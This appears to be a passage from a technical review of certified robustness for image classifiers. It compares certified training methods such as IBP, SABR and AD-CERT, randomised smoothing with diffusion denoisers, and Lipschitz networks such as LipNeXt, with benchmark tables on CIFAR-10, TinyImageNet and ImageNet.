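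The main difficulty is that the ranges widen at every layer. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1 and mixed signs. Random changes to the inputs would mostly cancel, so their size would stay about the same, but the IBP radius grows tenfold per layer. After six layers, a radius of 0.01 has become 10,000. Linear bounds grow more slowly, but they also loosen with every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and branch-and-bound then has too many cases to check.

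*Certified training* therefore makes the bound part of the training objective. In IBP training, the software computes the lowest margin that IBP allows against each wrong class and calculates the loss as if the network had produced those margins. This gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss, while an attack gives a lower one:

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss

Reducing the IBP loss lowers a guaranteed upper limit on the true worst-case loss. An untrained network's output ranges are too wide to learn from at the full perturbation budget, so training starts with a budget of zero and raises it gradually. Early versions needed hundreds of epochs to do this, but better starting weights later shortened the process.

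Training a network to have narrow ranges lowers its ordinary accuracy. In the first example above, IBP training would shrink the weights on h₁ and h₂, even though they are harmless. In a real network, it similarly removes useful calculations whose uncertainties cancel in reality but add up under IBP. In an earlier benchmark, plain IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 gave 67.5% clean accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy, while adversarially trained networks of the same design reach about 88% clean accuracy.

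### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training on tighter bounds has usually given worse networks than training on IBP, even though tighter bounds penalise fewer harmless calculations and so should reduce this loss. The usual explanation, from Jovanović and colleagues (2022), is that tighter bounds make the training loss harder to minimise. CROWN, for example, normally sets the slope α to 0 or 1, depending on whether a ReLU's input range extends further below or above zero. A tiny change in the weights can flip this choice and make the bound jump, which the gradient doesn't reflect, whereas IBP bounds change continuously.

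Tighter bounds sometimes train better networks than looser ones. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the final bound, often shifting to pure IBP as training goes on. When Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned both methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy, against 69.2% and 56.0% for IBP. The best settings used the tighter CROWN bound more at 2/255 and hardly at all at 8/255. A tighter bound therefore helps when training can still follow its gradient, and looseness is not an advantage in itself.

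### Mixing attacks with bounds

Since the attack loss is too low and the IBP loss too high, most recent methods aim for something in between:

- **SABR** runs an attack to find a damaging picture, then applies IBP to a small box around it instead of the whole ball. A smaller box gives narrower ranges.
- **TAPS** splits the network in two. IBP bounds the output of the first part, and an attack then searches within those bounds for the values that do most harm in the second part. **STAPS** does the same starting from SABR's small box.
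- **MTL-IBP** adds the two losses with weights: (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss. (This α is unrelated to the slope above.)

None of these training losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates still hold, because a separate verifier checks the trained network over the whole ball.

### AD-CERT

AD-CERT, a method from June 2026, replaces the attack loss with lessons from a second network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a "teacher" adversarially. They then train a "student" of the same design with the loss

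(1 − α) · KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x_adv) ) + α · IBP loss

Here x_adv is a picture that PGD has altered to fool the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities on this picture are from the teacher's on the clean one. The IBP loss involves only the student and the correct label. Its weight α was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.005 for TinyImageNet, so a small share of IBP loss can be enough.

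An ordinary label for a picture of a dog assigns 100% to dog, so the loss keeps falling as the dog score pulls further ahead of the others. If a teacher assigns 80% to dog and 20% to cat, the target is a finite score difference of ln(80/20), or about 1.4. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. Smaller score differences may also help because they need smaller weights, which keep the ranges narrow.

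They tested the method on a seven-layer network called CNN7, the standard design in this field:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
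| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros for the teachers come from only ten pictures each, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. De Palma's figure for a different TinyImageNet teacher is 17.4%, which suggests the last zero may be too low.

For the AD-CERT networks, the accuracy guaranteed by the proof is close to the accuracy measured under attack. At 8/255, true robustness must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, whereas the teacher's could be anywhere from near zero to 41.99%.

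The teacher's robustness seems to matter little. At 8/255, replacing the adversarially trained teacher with an ordinary one lowered certified accuracy only from 35.85% to 35.37%. CC-IBP, a closely related method without a teacher, scored 34.80%. Attacking the student during training matters much more. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP loss and had a student copy a robust teacher on clean images alone, its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was 0.5%.

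### How AD-CERT compares with other certified training

De Palma's CC-DIST also uses an adversarially trained teacher, but the student copies the values in the teacher's second-to-last layer instead of its class probabilities. The table below gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The first four rows come from Kaulen and colleagues' careful retuning, the TAPS row from an earlier benchmark, and the last two from the papers that introduced those methods.

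| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.1 / 64.2 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
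| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only by about half a point at 2/255 and less at 8/255. Melis and colleagues report a lead of up to 5.4 points over CC-DIST, but they compared against their own retrained CC-DIST, which certified 59.8% at 2/255 instead of the 64.6% that De Palma reported. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP beats AD-CERT by 2.5 points with nearly the same clean accuracy, so tuning can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

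Many of these figures are also too high because researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test set. De Palma did this to keep results comparable, as did Kaulen and colleagues. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings using held-out training images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. Well-tuned IBP, the oldest method in the table, certifies 35.4% of images, half a percentage point less than AD-CERT. SortNet, whose design limits how fast its output can change as its input changes, reaches 40.4%, so the other methods may be limited by ReLU networks or by the IBP bounds used to train them.

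### What training and certification cost

Melis and colleagues also list how long training on one batch takes. T is the time for an ordinary forward and backward pass, M is the number of attack steps, K is the number of classes, and F is the time for a forward pass through the teacher. For TAPS, t is the part of T spent in the first half of the split network. The last two columns are worked examples that assume ten classes, a forward pass that takes a third of T, and a split in the middle of the network.

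| Method | Cost per batch | 1 attack step | 8 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | T | 1T | 1T |
| PGD adversarial training | (M + 1)T | 2T | 9T |
| IBP | 2T | 2T | 2T |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 3T | 10T |
| AD-CERT | (M + 2)T + F | 3.3T | 10.3T |
| CC-DIST | (M + 2)T + most of F | about 3.3T | about 10.3T |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 11T | 46T |
| STAPS | TAPS + (M + 1)T | 13T | 55T |

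These counts are somewhat too high for methods with many attack steps, because they treat each step as a full training pass. They also leave out training the teacher. Even so, most certified training takes only a little more computation per batch than adversarial training with the same attack, and plain IBP can take much less. TAPS is the exception because it runs a separate attack for each class.

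For AD-CERT, certification took longer than training. Training on part of one A100 GPU took 7.4 hours for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 4.4 hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 24.9 hours for TinyImageNet. Certifying the test images took 72.5, 9.9 and 42.8 hours respectively.

The verifier ran its tests from fastest to slowest. It discarded pictures that the network misclassified or that AutoAttack could alter to cause a misclassification, then tried IBP, CROWN, CROWN with adjustable slopes, and finally branch-and-bound for up to 400 seconds per picture. At 2/255, about 330 of the 10,000 test pictures withstood AutoAttack but were never certified. If each used the full 400 seconds, together they took half of the 72.5 hours. At 8/255 there were only 85 such pictures, which helps explain why certification was so much faster.

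### Comparison with adversarial training

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) found that certified training usually gave lower clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training. The AD-CERT results compare networks of the same design and budget. On TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified network is now only two to four points behind its teacher under AutoAttack, though it still loses seven to nine points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it loses five points under attack and twenty points of clean accuracy.

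In some settings, certified training has produced networks that resist attacks better than adversarially trained ones. On MNIST digits with a budget of 0.3, AD-CERT scored 94.6% under AutoAttack, while its teacher scored 93.8%. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues found that at large budgets on CIFAR-10, plain IBP training could resist attacks better than training against ten-step PGD. They found this with shallower networks and longer training, so it doesn't show that IBP is generally the better defence.

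Comparing networks of equal size also hides adversarial training's greatest advantage, which is that it works on much larger ones. Bartoldson and colleagues' record robust accuracy of 73.7% is twice AD-CERT's certified accuracy at the same perturbation budget, although none of that 73.7% has been proved.

### The largest networks and datasets

Certified training research in 2026 still mainly uses the CNN7 architecture and images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The largest dataset in these comparisons is a version of ImageNet that keeps all 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images but shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels. On this dataset, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, De Palma's CC-DIST averaged 28.6% clean accuracy, 18.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 14.1% certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network of the same design reached 40.3% clean accuracy and 25.3% under AutoAttack.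 Training the certified network took about four days on one GPU, and verification took about twelve days.

De Palma acknowledges that branch-and-bound is too slow to check pictures as they arrive in a running system. An operator could use IBP or CROWN alone, but at small budgets these methods would fail to certify many pictures that branch-and-bound can.

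## How can random noise or built-in limits on sensitivity give a guarantee, and at what price?

Bound propagation has to follow a range of inputs through every layer, which has so far limited it to small networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this layer-by-layer tracking by treating the network as a black box and testing it on noisy copies of the picture. Lipschitz networks avoid it by using layers that cannot magnify a change, so one limit on sensitivity holds for every picture. Both methods work most naturally with the ℓ2 ball, whereas the certified training results above were for the ℓ∞ ball.

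### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to picture x many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + noise) = c )

Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class, and p_B the share for the runner-up. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that g gives the same answer for every change of ℓ2 length below

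R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 99% becomes 2.33. In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the runner-up received every vote the winner did not. The radius is then σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. This shortcut can understate the guaranteed radius. With the same σ, if the winner has 70% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the full formula gives 0.45 and the shortcut gives 0.26.

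For a sense of scale, a change of length 1.0 could move a thousand colour values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

### Why the vote cannot flip inside the radius

Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and an attacker shifts the picture x by δ. The noisy copies now come from a cloud centred on x + δ instead of x. We know only that f returns A on 99% of the original cloud, so the proof has to hold for the worst f that fits this fact.

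That classifier answers B on 1% of the original cloud, and it does the most harm if that 1% lies where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original, which is farthest out in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side and B beyond it. To leave 99% of the original cloud on A's side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from x, or 1.16 when σ is 0.5.

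As the cloud moves towards this boundary, A loses votes. It has 91% of the vote after a shift of 0.5 and 63% after a shift of 1.0. The vote is tied at 1.16, when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. A loses votes no faster under any other f that fits the facts. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because f might be this worst case.

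The proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier f works internally, so f can be any size. The noise doesn't have to be small either. On a 224-by-224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius of 1.16.

### The sampling cost

Nobody can calculate a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is above one half, their procedure returns the class and a radius; otherwise it abstains.

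The number of copies limits the radius even when the network makes no mistakes. If the true share is p, the chance that all n copies agree is pⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.001, unanimous votes therefore show only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The table gives the resulting limits. Its times are based on the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed to process 100,000 copies of one ImageNet picture on a 2018 graphics card.

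| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ | 0.75 | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.5σ | 1.23 | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.2σ | 1.60 | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.8σ | 1.91 | 110 s |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.3σ | 2.17 | 18 min |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Certifying all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set at 110 seconds each would take one graphics card 64 days, so researchers usually certify 1,000 or fewer.

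An operator who wants only the smoothed classifier's answer, without a radius, needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie, even with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius.

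The copies don't depend on each other, so an operator can shorten the wait by spreading them over many processors, although the total amount of computing stays the same. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add that smoothing needs only enough memory to hold the model, while bound propagation needs much more.

### Classifiers that can cope with noise

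A vote is useful only if the base classifier recognises noisy pictures, which ordinary networks don't. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with added noise. Later researchers improved on this, for example by adversarially training the base classifier against attacks on the smoothed classifier, but all these methods require a specially trained network.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement by placing a second network, trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as f, so the proof still applies. The results were modest because the denoiser wasn't good enough.

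Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, turned out to be much better denoisers. They are trained to predict the clean original from pictures with varying amounts of noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained neither. Smoothing adds noise of variance σ² to a picture, whereas a diffusion model's input has its pixel values multiplied by √α before noise of variance 1 − α is added, where α depends on the step of the noising process. After scaling, the two match at the step where (1 − α)/α = σ². The software therefore multiplies the noisy picture by √α, runs the diffusion model at that step, and passes the denoised picture to the classifier.

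Diffusion models normally remove noise from an image over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues used only one. The result is blurry but mostly faithful. The usual process adds fresh noise at each step and tends to produce sharp details that were not in the picture, sometimes turning it into a different object. A newer sampler without the fresh noise did better than a single step. With σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 36% to 54%. But it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, which would multiply an already large amount of computation.

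Even one denoising step leaves errors in the picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore fine-tuned the classifier by applying adversarial training to the noise. They drew random noise, changed it by one gradient step to make the denoised picture harder to classify, and trained the classifier on the result.

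The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, using the best σ for each radius.

| Smoothing method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (trained on noise) | 67 / 49 | 57 / 37 | 44 / 12 |
| Salman and colleagues (custom denoiser) | 60 / 33 | 38 / 14 | – |
| Carlini and colleagues (diffusion, no training) | 83 / 71 | 77 / 54 | 60 / 13 |
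| Hedayatnia and colleagues (diffusion, fine-tuned) | 79 / 74 | 79 / 64 | 68 / 29 |

Some of the gain since 2019 comes from better classifiers. Carlini and colleagues used one that was trained on extra data and reaches 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. The 2025 figures rest on only 100 test pictures, so the 74% has a standard error of about four points. Hedayatnia and colleagues found the same ordering on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at radii of 0.75 and above. At 0.25, an older method without a denoiser did better, with 75% certified compared with 70%.

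The denoiser adds computing time for every copy. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 copies per second on an A100, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes per picture. For ImageNet, they report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. Taken literally, this means over four hours for the 10,000 copies of one picture. If they meant 1.5 seconds per batch, which seems more likely because they certified 1,000 pictures, it means about eight minutes.

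### More noise, larger radius, lower accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ, so adding noise seems an easy way to increase it. But noise also hides the picture, which lowers p_A and eventually changes the winner. The results of Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet show both effects:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
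| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros result from sampling. With 10,000 copies, no certified radius can exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.25 and 1.60 for σ = 0.5. The classifier may well be robust beyond these limits, but 10,000 copies are too few to prove it.

An operator has to choose the noise level σ before knowing how strong the attacks will be. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 makes it possible to certify 13% of pictures at a radius of 3.0, but it lowers clean accuracy by 23 points and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 21 points.

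### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ attacker may move every colour value by ε, so the total change to a picture with d values can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d. A certified ℓ2 radius R therefore protects against an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, √d is 388, so a radius of 1.0 covers changes of about two thirds of a step per colour value, where the full range is 255 steps. The usual ImageNet budget of four steps requires a radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius would require σ = 1.6, well above the noise levels in the table.

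The conversion can work well on smaller pictures and budgets. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 2/255 requires a radius of 0.43. After fine-tuning their classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of test pictures at radius 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. This implies at least 65.5% at 2/255 under ℓ∞, slightly more than AD-CERT's 65.1%, with 12 points more clean accuracy. The comparison favours smoothing somewhat, because its classifier was trained on a much larger dataset and its guarantee is only probabilistic. The advantage disappears at 8/255, which requires a radius of 1.74. Even at radius 1.0, smoothing certified only 35.5%, no better than AD-CERT at the full 8/255.

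Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that replacing Gaussian noise, which spreads equally in all directions, with noise of another shape doesn't give better guarantees for the ℓ∞ box. Their argument uses a classifier that adds up all the colour values and decides by the total. An attacker who raises each value by ε raises the total by εd, while independent noise makes the total vary by only about σ√d, so the attack has a larger effect than the noise once ε exceeds roughly σ/√d. The shape of the noise hardly matters, because the sum of many independent random numbers is close to Gaussian. Noise spread evenly over a box does even worse, with a certifiable ℓ∞ radius that falls as 1/d.

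*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang et al., 2020) extended the result to every smoothing method that uses only the share of correct votes. A method that gathers more information about the base classifier could avoid the limit, but one such algorithm was 100 times slower.

Cohen and colleagues note that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing and averaging them cancels the noise. Going from 56 to 224 pixels per side replaces each pixel with 16, which in principle allows four times the σ and so four times the radius. This eases the problem when an image gains dimensions through finer resolution, but not when someone needs a larger ℓ∞ radius at a fixed resolution.

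### A certificate from the margin

A network with a known Lipschitz constant L needs no sampling. Its list of class scores, treated as a vector, can move by at most L times the length of the change in the picture. Suppose the top score leads the next one by a margin M. To erase the lead with the shortest possible movement, an attacker lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the other by M/2. By Pythagoras, this movement has length

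√( (M/2)² + (M/2)² ) = M/√2

The attacker can't move the scores that far unless L times the length of δ is at least M/√2. The answer is therefore safe for every change of ℓ2 length below

R = M / (√2 · L)

If L is 1 and the scores are 0.9 for dog and 0.2 for cat, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.49. The network computes these scores anyway, so the certificate takes one forward pass and a division.

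Most ordinary networks also have a finite Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a quick upper limit. A linear layer's constant is the most that its weights can stretch any vector, and a ReLU's is 1. The product is usually far too high because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. For example, if one layer doubles one number and halves another, and the next does the reverse, together they change nothing. Their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For ten such pairs the product is over a million, so the certificates would be a million times too small.

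A better estimate wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary training doesn't make a network insensitive. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau and colleagues, compares a standard 56-layer network, ResNet-56, with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1. On one CIFAR-10 picture, ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 reduces it to zero. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same picture, though by the formula its margin is only about 0.34. That radius holds in every direction, while the 0.07 comes from a search in one plane, so ResNet-56's real boundary could be even closer.

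### Three ways to impose the limit

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate the constant of the whole network. Designers avoid this by making every layer preserve length. An orthogonal weight matrix W, for which WᵀW equals the identity I, rotates or reflects its input without stretching or shrinking it. A chain of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which matches the product of the layers' constants. It is difficult to keep the weights orthogonal while training changes them.

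The simplest way to limit sensitivity is to add a penalty to the loss, such as (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖², which grows as the weights move away from orthogonality. Training has to balance this penalty against the classification loss, so the weights end up only nearly orthogonal and the limit on sensitivity isn't strict.

Parameterisation enforces the limit exactly. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns it into valid weights. For example, the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal whatever θ is. The software has to evaluate the formula and compute gradients through it in every layer at every training step. After training, it can often store the weights and skip the formula. Convolutions, which apply the same small filter across a picture, are harder to parameterise, and several methods have to work with the picture's frequencies instead of its pixels.

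The newest approach builds the limit into the optimiser. The weights start out orthogonal, and each update keeps them orthogonal. The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, then multiplies the weights by a small rotation. Brau and colleagues know of no way to apply this directly to convolution filters.

These techniques produce useful certificates only if the network also learns large margins. To certify a radius of 0.5 with L = 1, a picture needs a margin of at least 0.71. Training therefore typically subtracts the required margin from the correct class's score before calculating the loss, so that this score has to exceed the others by that much. An ordinary network could achieve this by scaling up all its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network has to move its decision boundaries away from the pictures, which often lowers clean accuracy.

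### Why attention doesn't fit

Transformers, the design behind language models and many recent image classifiers, contain attention layers that have no Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token (a piece of the input) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens with each other, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

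Suppose three tokens are single numbers: t, 10 and −10. In the simplest attention layer, the output for t is the average of the three, with weights proportional to exp(t²), exp(10t) and exp(−10t). At t = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. If t rises slightly, weight shifts from −10 to 10, and the output rises 67 times as fast as t. With tokens of 100 and −100, it rises 6,667 times as fast. This sensitivity grows without limit as the tokens get larger, so no single L bounds it for every input.

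Some researchers have replaced the products with squared distances, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows with input length. Others have replaced every part of the transformer with a Lipschitz version. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed *LipNeXt*, a Lipschitz network without attention or convolutions, to scale as transformers do. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels one position up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The shifts have no trainable weights, but removing them lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10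 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The optimiser keeps the mixing matrices orthogonal. Computing an exact matrix exponential for each update would be slow, but updates in a large network are tiny, so two to four terms of the exponential's series are usually enough. A correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error. The method also works with low-precision numbers, which modern chips process quickly. As a result, training a one-billion-weight LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million weights.

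The table gives clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius. The radius 0.14 is rounded from 36/255, the usual radius for Lipschitz networks.

| Network | Weights | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet with generated pictures | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
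| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1.0, this is a large improvement for Lipschitz networks. At radius 0.14, the 2-billion-weight LipNeXt model beats BRONet by only half a percentage point, despite having over twenty times as many weights. However, BRONet used generated pictures in this comparison and LipNeXt did not. Certified accuracy rises slowly with model size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, increasing the number of weights from about 64 million to 1 billion raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

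Smoothing remains far ahead on ImageNet. The 2019 classifier of Cohen and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with roughly 25 million weights, had a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0, against 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 57% against 41%. Smoothing needs 100,000 passes through the network for each certificate, though the network is much smaller than that LipNeXt.

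### What more data buys

On CIFAR-10, making LipNeXt larger eventually raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, the same robust overfitting that affects adversarial training. Generated pictures helped here too, raising the certified accuracy of a 256-million-weight LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 0.14 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at radius 0.42. Clean accuracy rose by only three points, so they mainly improved robustness. A network twice as large then reached 92.7% clean accuracy, with certified accuracy of 81.7% at 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42.

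Brau and colleagues cite Altstidl and colleagues (2024) for the finding that generated data helps Lipschitz networks, and report that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated pictures. They also cite Prach and Lampert (2025), who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of twenty points would take sixteen times as much data, and a gain of forty would take 256 times as much. Brau and colleagues conclude that adding data is effective but that researchers probably can't scale it up indefinitely.

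### Smoothing as a Lipschitz limit

Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks both certify a prediction by limiting how fast the class scores can change as the picture changes. In smoothing, the share of votes for a class changes gradually because the noise distributions around two nearby pictures overlap. However erratic the base classifier is, Φ⁻¹ of that share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so each transformed score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

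As the picture changes, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by at most the same amount, so the gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap by this rate gives the radius found by Cohen and colleagues, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Like the radius for a Lipschitz network, it is a margin divided by a limit on sensitivity. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because smoothing limits each score separately, so both can change at the maximum rate, while a Lipschitz network limits the movement of all the scores together. More noise lowers the limit on sensitivity but also reduces accuracy, much as lowering the limit does for a Lipschitz network.

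| | Randomised smoothing | Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None with public models, though fine-tuning helps | From scratch, with special layers or a special optimiser |
| Passes for a plain answer | About 100 or more | 1 |
| Passes for a certificate | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 | The same 1 |
| Base network | Any | No standard attention |
| Guarantee | Holds with a chosen probability, often 99.9% | Certain, if the constant is right |
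| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 | 54% to 64% with diffusion denoisers | 22% |

Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% failure rate unacceptable for security-critical uses, and argue that lowering it takes significantly more samples. Under the formula for unanimous votes, the increase appears modest. With 100,000 copies, cutting the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. The number of passes through the network is a much more serious obstacle. A service that certified every picture with 10,000 copies would need 10,000 times the computing of one that ran the same network once per picture, not counting the denoiser.

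## How much ordinary accuracy do adversarially trained models lose?

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but not what a similar network would score without the defence. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. *VanillaBench* calculates this loss for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench ("vanilla" is the field's word for a network trained in the ordinary way). The networks come from four lists, one of which uses CIFAR-100, a collection much like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The last four columns of the table give the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the adversarially trained networks and four different undefended references.

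| List | Networks | Average clean accuracy | Best undefended | Median undefended | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

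The most robust network on the first list, a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best undefended network has 99.5% clean accuracy. On the 10,000 unaltered test pictures, the robust network makes about 640 mistakes, compared with about 50 for the undefended one.

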